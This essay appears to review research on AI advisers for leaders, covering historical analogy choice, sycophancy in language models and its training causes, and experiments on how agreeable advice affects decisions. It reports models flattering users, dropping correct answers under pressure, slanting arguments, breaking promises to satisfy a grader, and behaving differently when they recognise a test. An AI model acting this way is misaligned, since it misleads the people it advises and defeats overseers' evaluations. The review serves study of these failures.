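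Newer models are much better than small ones at telling stories that share a deeper meaning from those that are only superficially alike. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) gave models a story and 20 others to rank. Some of the 20 illustrated the same proverb as the original story, and some of the rest resembled it only superficially. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored a true match above a false one about 89% of the time. Two small Llama models did so between 45% and 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

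Analogies between situations that look nothing alike may still be harder for models. In *ARCANA*, Chen and Wang (2026) reported in October that a range of language models did clearly worse than people on visual grid puzzles based on everyday objects and physical phenomena. I would give the story results more weight here, because those puzzles have little in common with diplomatic history, which models' training data covers extensively. But a story that illustrates a proverb has an agreed moral, while people still disagree about the lesson of the Munich conference.

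### Choosing one case

The model then has to pick an event or decide that none is suitable. In the self-reflection method, GPT-3.5 could reject all five candidates and ask for better ones, but it did so in only about 10% of cases. The researchers concluded that language models tend to accept the candidates they have, much as Ernest May thought American policymakers did.

Forcing the model through two extra rounds of criticism before it answered raised its average score on the 160 events slightly, from 3.93 to 4.03, but five rounds lowered it to 3.85. Perhaps the first candidates were usually good enough. Even the full self-reflection method scored only modestly higher than asking GPT-3.5 for an analogy outright, which scored 3.69. So an AI adviser's review of its own suggestion does not necessarily improve it much, and a leader should probably not treat that review as a second opinion.

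Models' choices of analogy are easier to judge when there is a correct answer. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* tested 199 business students and eight language models on problems of this kind. Participants first read two stories. In one, a doctor destroys a tumour by aiming several weak rays at it from different directions, because a single strong ray would harm healthy tissue. The other, about dolphins, involves survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survive to be counted. Each participant then tried to solve a business problem. The radiation story was the correct analogy for a problem about a factory's supplies, and the dolphin story for one in a personnel department. Some participants got a hint that they could use one of the stories, but not which one. The models followed the same procedure in 512 trials.

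Among the 107 students who got no hint, this is how many said they had used the radiation story:

| | Used the story | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Story fits the student's problem | 3 | 45 |
| Story does not fit | 4 | 55 |

Seven students used the story and three of them were right to, so precision was 3 out of 7, or 43%. The story would have helped 48 students and only three of them used it, so recall was 3 out of 48, or 6%. The students did better with the dolphin story. Thirteen used it, all of them correctly, but another 46 didn't use it when it would have helped. Across both stories, precision was 80% and recall was 15%.

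A model that used the radiation story for all 107 problems would have perfect recall and a precision of 45% (48 out of 107), slightly better than the students'. But it would misapply the story 59 times, while the students did so four times. For a leader deciding whether to go to war, the number of convincing false analogies they receive may matter more than either percentage.

The real models behaved somewhat like this once they had the hint. Their recall was close to 100%, compared with 20% to 40% for students given the same hint. The students' precision was 70% to 75%. Several models scored much lower, but the reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, matched the students or came close. Without the hint, most models had almost no recall or precision. The finding that models miss very few analogies therefore applies only when someone has told them there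 is one to find.

The researchers thought the models treated the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy, whether or not it fitted. A leader who asks "What does this remind you of?" gives a similar hint, but with no guarantee that a good match exists, so an adviser may offer a precedent that doesn't fit. If the leader asks only what to do, the adviser may never mention a useful precedent.

Ordinary and reasoning models also made different mistakes. Ordinary models often matched surface details, for example by turning the "targeted beams" of the radiation story into "targeted training programs" for the personnel department. Reasoning models were more likely to invent a causal pattern. They argued that because the doctor had split one ray into several, the company should split its single training programme into a different one for each department. This argument is coherent, but it misses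 the actual problem, survivorship bias. The equivalent in foreign policy would be a well-organised explanation of why a neighbouring country is following Hitler's plan step by step, when in fact it is afraid of being attacked. A leader would find that harder to dismiss than a remark that the neighbour, like Nazi Germany, has a dictator.

These results don't show that people are simply better at choosing. The students' high precision without a hint rests on only 20 uses of a story. Even with a hint, only 4 of 46 students solved the factory problem and 17 of 46 the personnel problem, while the reasoning models generally solved more than half. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and McGovern and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones match structure better. The researchers expected the gap to narrow.

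In the meantime, they recommended that models produce a wide range of candidates and people filter them. This may suit a company choosing a pricing plan. But the students had no stake in the answer and no preference between the stories, whereas a prime minister who already wants to send troops will probably examine 1914 more harshly than 1938, as Khong thought Johnson's advisers did with the analogies they disliked. Such a leader could easily choose worse from a long list than a model would alone. If training has also taught the model to agree with the user, it may list 1938 first.

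## Why language models agree with their users

Training may be one reason a model lists 1938 first for a prime minister who wants to send troops. Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people tend to like hearing that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for this explanation. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), which introduces a later sycophancy test, Sharma and colleagues found that major assistants slanted their feedback to suit users, revised answers when challenged, conformed to users' opinions and copied their mistakes. They also found that preference models gave higher scores to answers that matched users' beliefs.

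Researchers have since worked out how training could turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in models to agree. But they have found that raters' preference is weaker than this explanation suggests, and that models defer to claims in general, not only to the user's.

### How training can magnify a slight preference

In preference training, developers train a preference model to predict which answers raters will choose, then train the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

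The scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This means that the odds in favour of $A$ are $e^{r_A-r_B}$, so a bigger gap between the scores stands for a more lopsided choice.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when developers train an assistant on such scores. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and let $c$ be the weight of the penalty. The best trade-off between a high score and little drift is to give each answer with probability

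$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/c}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the formula divides the score by $c$, a light penalty magnifies small differences between scores.

Suppose the prime minister's question has only two possible answers, one agreeing that the crisis resembles 1938 and one proposing 1914 instead. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the odds in its favour are 1.5. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the original model's odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that originally chose each answer half the time would now agree 98% of the time, even though raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time.

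The result depends heavily on the starting point, the penalty and the raters:

| Original model agrees | Raters prefer agreement | Penalty weight | Trained model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 50% | 51% | 0.1 | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.1 | 2% |
| 10% | 60% | 0.1 | 86% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.1 | 37% |

The same process almost eliminates agreement if raters slightly prefer responses that correct the user. It also has less effect on a model that was already nearly certain of its answer. A model is probably less certain about which past crisis the present one resembles than about the boiling point of water, so the process may affect historical analogies more than most factual questions.

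Real training only approximates the formula, because developers have limited comparison data and computing power. Scores reflect accuracy, clarity and other qualities as well as agreement.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the bias is towards whatever view the user has expressed, so it can arise even if the training data covers both sides of an issue equally. Nor does it require raters to favour hawks or doves. A model trained this way could agree with every user and still look balanced on average, though a paired test would reveal the bias.

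### How much raters prefer agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested whether raters prefer agreement. It used a language model to grade how far each answer in three collections of human choices validated what the user had said. The choices in Anthropic's HH-RLHF came from paid crowdworkers, those in Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and those in Community Alignment from people in five countries. The last column below excludes ties.

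| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 60% in the example above is therefore close to what two of the three collections contain. But raters often preferred agreement when the user was right, and agreeing with a correct user is not a fault in an assistant. Historical analogies are most like the claims that Bhattacharjee and colleagues classed as contested, which have real evidence or expert disagreement on both sides. On contested factual claims, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 9.8 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 7.8 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.1 in Community Alignment.

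They concluded that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They also noted that a collection full of correct claims could still teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded. They did not test this by training models on the collections, and the more agreeable answers may have been preferred for other reasons, such as being better written.

Preference models show a similarly mixed pattern. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. Publicly available preference models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement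 rose on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score and fell on the rest.

When raters cannot look up the answer to a question, such as whether a border crisis is another Munich, they may favour the reply that sounds more supportive or matches their own opinion. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, but they have not tested this. A leader who suggests an analogy and then clicks a thumbs-up button under the reply is in that position.

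Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that judges answers against written criteria, but this does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for 20 admirable-sounding values. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training on criteria that emphasised these values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised the opposite values. The difference is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. For 20 values picked at random, the difference went in both directions.

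### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which training changes made a widely used model more sycophantic. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

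The update combined several changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data. Another change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional source of reward. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' approval also helped the update pass its tests. The small group who tried it before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It later called that the wrong decision.

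OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Such feedback would be a particular problem for historical analogies. A prime minister who approves of a comparison with 1938 does so before anyone knows whether the neighbouring country would back down. If troops go in, the prime minister may never find out.

Neither statement quantifies each change's contribution, so the episode is weak evidence that the thumbs-up data was the main cause. It is better evidence that a single update can make a commercial model noticeably more sycophantic without its developer catching the problem in time. A government would therefore need to retest its AI adviser after each update.

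### Models also defer to other sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the usual explanation overstates the role of the user's approval. They gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. Claims from apparently credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own opinion did. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

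The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, but this made little difference. They concluded that models adjust their answers to whatever information a prompt contains, which is usually useful, and that sycophancy arises when models give too much weight to a user's unsupported claim.

The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Preference training could be a cause, since it may have led the models to give more weight to the user's claims. The experiment may also have hidden some approval-seeking, because the researchers told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would count.

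If this account is right, a model that resists sycophancy may also resist good evidence. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. An adviser that doesn't defer when the prime minister says "this is 1938 again" might also be slow to accept intercepted plans showing that the neighbour does intend to take the whole country. But the prime minister could mislead a more responsive adviser by writing "my intelligence chief says this is another Munich" instead of "I think".

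In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how agreement arises inside seven smaller models. The models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, processes text through 32 successive layers. It began to prefer the user's answer around layers 16 to 19 and never strongly preferred the correct one. When users claimed to be experts, the agreement rate changed by at most 4.4 points in any model. This suggests that the prime minister's title alone would have little effect on models like these, though larger models may respond to it differently.

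The user's opinion seems to enter the process earlier than that. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that it begins to influence the same Llama model around layer 12, while the model's answer is settled only from layer 17 onwards. A small set of attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, carried the opinion. Switching them off removed most of the agreement and barely reduced accuracy on questions with no opinion attached.

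Asking "Are you sure?" worked mainly through different attention heads, several of which seemed to suppress the model's original correct answer. A developer who fixed one kind of agreement might therefore leave the other unfixed. If models handle analogies in a similar way, a leader's opinion could influence the choice of historical case before the model has settled on one. But these experiments used small models and mostly science questions with known answers, so they offer only limited evidence about how models would advise a leader on a border crisis.

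### Four forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy can affect a historical analogy in at least four ways, and some are much easier to notice than others:

| Form | Example from the border crisis | How someone could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | The prime minister says that Munich kept the peace for years, and the adviser agrees, although Germany occupied Prague six months later | Check the fact |
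| Flattery | The adviser praises the prime minister's Churchillian foresight | Read the answer |
| Giving way under pressure | The adviser drops 1914 when the prime minister asks "Are you sure?" | Compare the answers before and after |
| Selecting only supporting considerations | The adviser lists four real parallels with 1938 and leaves out the neighbour's fear of attack | Know what a complete answer would contain |

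Models differ widely in how often they agree when they should not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, more than 3,000 messages designed to invite such agreement, and the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages that showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that showed the most. A leader who sounds certain may therefore get worse advice than one who asks for objections, even from the same model.

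Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Officials who try to help a leader's AI adviser by describing that leader's views and history to it could make its advice less accurate.

Giving way under pressure may be a bigger problem in AI agents, which work in many steps and often receive feedback along the way. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models from 2025 or earlier judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure? Please reconsider" changed 4% to 11% of their answers. When the user insisted that the model was wrong, models abandoned a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of all trials.

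Jittham reports that accuracy fell by 6.3 points on average under this pressure, but the figures are hard to reconcile. Models gave up a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points. The experiment also used only short conversations, without the tools or planning that agents use. It supports the claim that pressure makes these models less accurate, but provides little evidence about how sycophancy grows over a long task.

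The fourth form is the most worrying for analogies, because an adviser can produce it using only true statements. Suppose six accurate points about the border crisis favour the comparison with 1938 and six favour 1914. An adviser who mentions all six points for 1938 and only one for 1914 has said nothing false, but the prime minister would get a misleading picture. Such an answer is legitimate if the prime minister asked for the case for intervention, but not if the question was which past crisis fits best.

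Models seem especially prone to agree with users on questions that have no settled answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examines the written reasoning of three models in cases where they sided with the user. On factual questions, the reasoning often supported one answer and then switched abruptly to the user's, and it sometimes contained invented facts or faulty calculations. On subjective questions, the main flaw was one-sided reasoning. Asking a model to show its reasoning might therefore not expose the problem, since the reasoning could leave out the same considerations as the answer.

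Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found more evidence that models adapt their positions on contested political questions. They gave models short biographies of imaginary users. The models' positions became more liberal when the biography described the user as liberal, and more conservative when it described the user as conservative. A stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education.

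*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by stating a belief and then asking a yes-or-no question about it. Two of its ten topics were historical judgements, on whether the Second World War was justified and whether the French Revolution harmed society overall. Across the ten topics, answers tended to follow the stated belief, even on factual matters. But a yes-or-no answer does not show which considerations a model would leave out of a briefing. Most of the other tests described here use questions with a known answer, so they would also miss a slanted selection of facts.

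### Learning to please the grader

Developers now train models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Although a program has no opinions to flatter, a model can still learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever its users or developers want.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. The researchers then set a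 coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had claimed that the grader valued finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had claimed that it valued honesty. An early version was far less sensitive to what it had learned about the grader, breaking its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In a wider set of coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users.

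This is only indirect evidence about advice, because the versions of o3 had no safety training and the tasks mainly involved code. A model that tries to satisfy its grader may also not try to please a prime minister, unless it treats the prime minister's approval as its grade.

But the finding does suggest a problem for testing AI advisers. A model that recognised a paired test could give the consistent answers it expected the testers to reward, then go back to agreeing with the leader in a real crisis. Højmark and colleagues published examples of models that recognised experiments as tests and answered accordingly, though they selected these examples and did not say how common such cases are in ordinary conversation.

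### What counts as sycophantic, and to whom

All these experiments measure what models write, and most don't include the people who would read it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that used five methods: describing an imaginary user, asking "Are you sure?", inserting misleading words, pairing images with misleading text, and having a language model judge the answers. None of the studies measured whether people saw the answers as sycophantic.

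Batzner and colleagues object that sycophancy ordinarily means insincere flattery to gain favour, which a model's change of answer does not establish. They recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" for studies that do not ask people. They also note that the methods measure different things, so their results are hard to compare. An "Are you sure?" test, for instance, may show only that a model's answers are unstable.

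The criticism of the word is fair, but a definition based on whether the answer gets worse, like the Duke group's, does not depend on a model's motives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automated grader matched human judgements on about 92% of items, though the human judges were researchers and other experts, not the people receiving the advice. Cheng and colleagues, and Conlon and Schwardmann, have since studied how agreeable answers affect the people who read them.

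Testing models without human participants helps with questions about heads of government, because the results don't depend on whether students or volunteers resemble presidents. A leader who uses a public chatbot gets the same trained model as everyone else. But a leader's questions may be longer and better informed than a test prompt, and a government may use a system with different training or instructions.

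Asking leaders which answers they found sycophantic would not reliably identify sycophancy either. Most would probably notice if an adviser compared them to Churchill, but a prime minister already convinced that the crisis is another 1938 may not notice that an answer leaves out the comparison with 1914, and may even consider the answer unusually objective.

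## Does agreeable AI advice change what people decide?

A prime minister who reads a one-sided case for the 1938 analogy may still decide not to send troops. Two large studies from 2026 tested how agreeable AI advice affects people, and their main results seem to conflict. In one, sycophantic answers made people surer they had been right in a quarrel. In the other, people who consulted a chatbot that favoured their side ended up closer to those who had leaned the other way.

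### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) first measures how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done or plan to do. It uses 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature.

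Their abstract states that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but this figure is a difference in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, gave the underlying rates for the advice requests. Among answers that took a clear position, people endorsed the user's action in 39%, and the models in 77% to 94%, or about 87% on average. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, a gap of 48 points. A 49% increase would have raised the rate only to 58%. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the 49% in its text, but its caption correctly puts the models 38 to 55 percentage points above people.

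The 49 appears to be an average of the results for the three collections, which were 48, 51 and 47. Only the first, for the advice requests, is a real comparison with people. The researchers chose forum posts that readers had condemned, so the human rate there was zero by design, and they had no human answers to the harmful statements. Most answers took no clear position, and the rates leave these out. Counting all answers to the advice requests, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in 39% and people did in 12%. Two of the smaller models did so about as rarely as people.

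The team then ran three experiments on a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four forum posts that readers had condemned, and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who got agreeable replies differed from those who got critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

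| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

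The agreeable chatbot may have had this effect partly because it rarely raised the other person's point of view. It did so in fewer than 10% of its messages in the live chats, far less often than the critical chatbot did. In the border crisis, an adviser like this would seldom discuss what the neighbour fears.

The second experiment bears on Yarhi-Milo's warning that AI gives a leader's own assumptions the authority of objective analysis. An AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had. Participants trusted the supposedly human replies more and rated them more highly, but the agreeable replies swayed both groups to a similar extent. The AI label therefore did not make flattery more persuasive, nor did it clearly protect people against it.

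The agreeable replies had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. This fits Yarhi-Milo's warning, but people may also call an adviser objective because it has just agreed with them. In the live chats, participants were about as likely to mention the agreeable chatbot's objectivity as the critical one's (7% and 8% of their written comments).

### Advice before a decision

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied people who had yet to choose, whereas the people in the live chats were judging what they had already done. Each of the 1,510 American participants received ten tasks from a set of 30 that other researchers had assembled. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market, playing a prisoner's dilemma and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. In most tasks, participants could gain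 or lose a few dollars.

Each task had four steps:

1. The participant read about the decision and said which way they were leaning.
2. A computer randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot, or a more sycophantic one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.
3. Those with a chatbot talked to it for about three minutes. The suggested opening message stated their leaning.
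4. They made their final choice.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too. Conlon and Schwardmann listed the arguments for each side of each decision and had another model check which ones came up. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the side the participant leaned toward. In all 30 tasks, it also tended to agree with participants and flatter them.

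To see whether this pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, the researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned towards a high answer and those who had leaned towards a low one. If $H$ and $L$ are those averages, the effect of a chatbot is

$$\Delta = (H_{\text{chat}} - L_{\text{chat}}) - (H_{\text{no chat}} - L_{\text{no chat}})$$

Suppose that, without AI, ministers who lean towards intervention would send 30,000 troops on average, and those who lean against it would send 10,000. If the first group sends 28,000 after consulting a chatbot and the second sends 12,000, the gap has fallen from 20,000 to 16,000, and $\Delta$ is −4,000. If the chatbot had pushed both groups further the way they already leaned, $\Delta$ would be positive.

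Across the 30 tasks, the ordinary chatbot brought the two groups about a fifth closer together:

| Condition | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the leaning | Gap between the groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

People who consulted the sycophantic chatbot ended up about as far apart as if they had consulted no one. Sycophancy therefore affected their choices by cancelling out the ordinary chatbot's moderating effect, not by making them more extreme.

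Most experts did not expect this result. Before releasing it, Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive choices further apart. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy itself would push them apart. The common worry about flattering chatbots therefore rests partly on an intuition that proved wrong in this test.

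### How a slanted adviser can moderate

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot moderated people's choices because it told them things they had not considered. Suppose a prime minister has thought of five reasons to send troops and one reason not to. A chatbot lists the same five reasons in favour and three against, two of them new. Its answer still leans towards sending troops, but the only new information in it is the two extra objections.

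Some of the results support this explanation. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The balance of arguments also predicted the effect on choices better than the chatbot's agreement or flattery did. This suggests that, with historical analogies, the cases an adviser mentions matter more than whether it praises the prime minister's foresight. A chatbot that lists 1938 first could still help if it also explains 1914.

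However, a more moderate choice is not always a better one. The researchers could measure improvement only in the tasks with correct answers, and foreign policy crises rarely have an answer that anyone can check at the time. If the prime minister is right to stand firm, a chatbot that talks them halfway to a compromise has done harm. The middle option can also be worse than either alternative, as when a small force is large enough to alarm the neighbour but too small to stop an invasion.

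The chatbots also made people more certain that they had chosen well. The more sycophantic one increased certainty more than the ordinary one did, although it seems to have improved accuracy less. A leader in the same position might make the same decision as they would have without the chatbot, but with more confidence. That could still matter if a more confident leader prepares less for failure or is slower to change course when things go badly.

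### Why the results differ

The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because they compared different things:

| | Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The participant's own conflict with someone they knew | 30 economic and social decisions |
| Timing | After the participant had acted | Before the final choice |
| Instructions to the AI | View the user's actions as justified, or as unjustified | Chat normally, or also build confidence in the leaning |
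| Group without AI | None | About a third of the tasks |
| Outcome | Ratings of one's own conduct and intentions | Choices, mostly for small sums of money |

The comparison group probably matters most. Cheng and colleagues told their critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", even though they had deliberately asked participants about conflicts in which either side might have a point. On a seven-point scale, people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after talking to the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. Nobody knows how they would have rated it without a chatbot, so the agreeable chatbot could have caused the whole difference (if they would have said 4.2) or none of it (if they would have said 5.2).

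Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval. An AI adviser that answers a question about timetables without commenting on the plan might therefore leave the prime minister thinking it approves.

The closest comparison in the other study is between its two chatbots, and the results agree. The gap between the groups was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. In both studies, a more agreeable AI left people more attached to their original position than a less agreeable one did. Only Conlon and Schwardmann could also compare using a chatbot with having no AI at all, and they found that the ordinary chatbot helped.

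The effect of agreeable advice may also depend on the subject. People can revise a mistaken stock market forecast with little discomfort, but admitting that they have wronged a sister is painful. Conlon and Schwardmann found moderation in moral tasks as well as in others, but the moral tasks were mostly decisions such as how to divide a few dollars, which reveal little about who someone is. They caution that sycophancy could have stronger effects in "more identity-laden or ego-relevant domains", and give politics and conflicts between people as possible examples.

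The evidence from politics is mixed. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, Rathje and colleagues tested chatbots on four polarised political issues and found that standard models had no effect on attitudes, while models told to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did. It is a reasonable guess that the moderating effect might fail for decisions tied to people's identity, but no one has yet shown that an ordinary chatbot makes people more extreme on such decisions than they would be alone.

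### Do people seek out agreement?

A leader can choose which AI adviser to consult and keep using the one that gives the most welcome advice. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They also rated their likelihood of using the same adviser again about 13% higher. The researchers concluded that companies have little commercial reason to make their models less sycophantic.

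Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot to the ordinary one. They found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that people always prefer more flattery. Both results make sense if people like an adviser that is broadly on their side, dislike one that condemns them, and gain nothing from further praise.

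Most commercial models may already be near that point. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About two-thirds were less slanted than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as slanted as its more sycophantic one. The researchers found no clear increase in sycophancy among models released since 2024.

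People may also prefer different advisers when they have a decision of their own to make. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants first read recommendations from AI advisers and later picked advisers for new tasks. Some advisers recommended the decision that fitted the participant's values, while others recommended a different decision but gave reasons that fitted those values. Participants' preferences shifted towards the first group when they had to pick an adviser. A leader might likewise admire an adviser whose reasons reflect his or her concerns but who recommends against a plan, and still consult one that supports it.

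Outside experiments, AI seems to help most people. When Anthropic introduced a large study of real conversations with its model Claude, it described AI's influence on users as helpful or productive in the vast majority of cases. The study also found conversations in which Claude confirmed speculative theories or wrote complete messages for users to send to partners and relatives. According to The Decoder, users in such cases asked what they should do and usually accepted the answer without objection. But conversation records cannot show what these people would have decided without Claude, so they are better evidence that people defer to AI than that deferring changed their lives.

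### Resisting a machine that is wrong

The participants in these studies were members of the public, and people with national security training might behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. It tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

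Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, and the public 9.0% of the time. These figures include many rounds in which the AI's advice was correct and so could not have misled anyone. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and background in AI.

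Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, but this figure probably overstates their distrust because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and the cadet kept it. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and about four-ninths of all rounds should have come with AI advice, so there should have been roughly 520 easy rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, which is nearly all of them.

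The cadets may have performed better because of their training or because they had more experience with AI. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people were more used to AI. The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in training (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public. If leaders respond as the cadets did, a company's description of its system could affect how much weight leaders give its advice.

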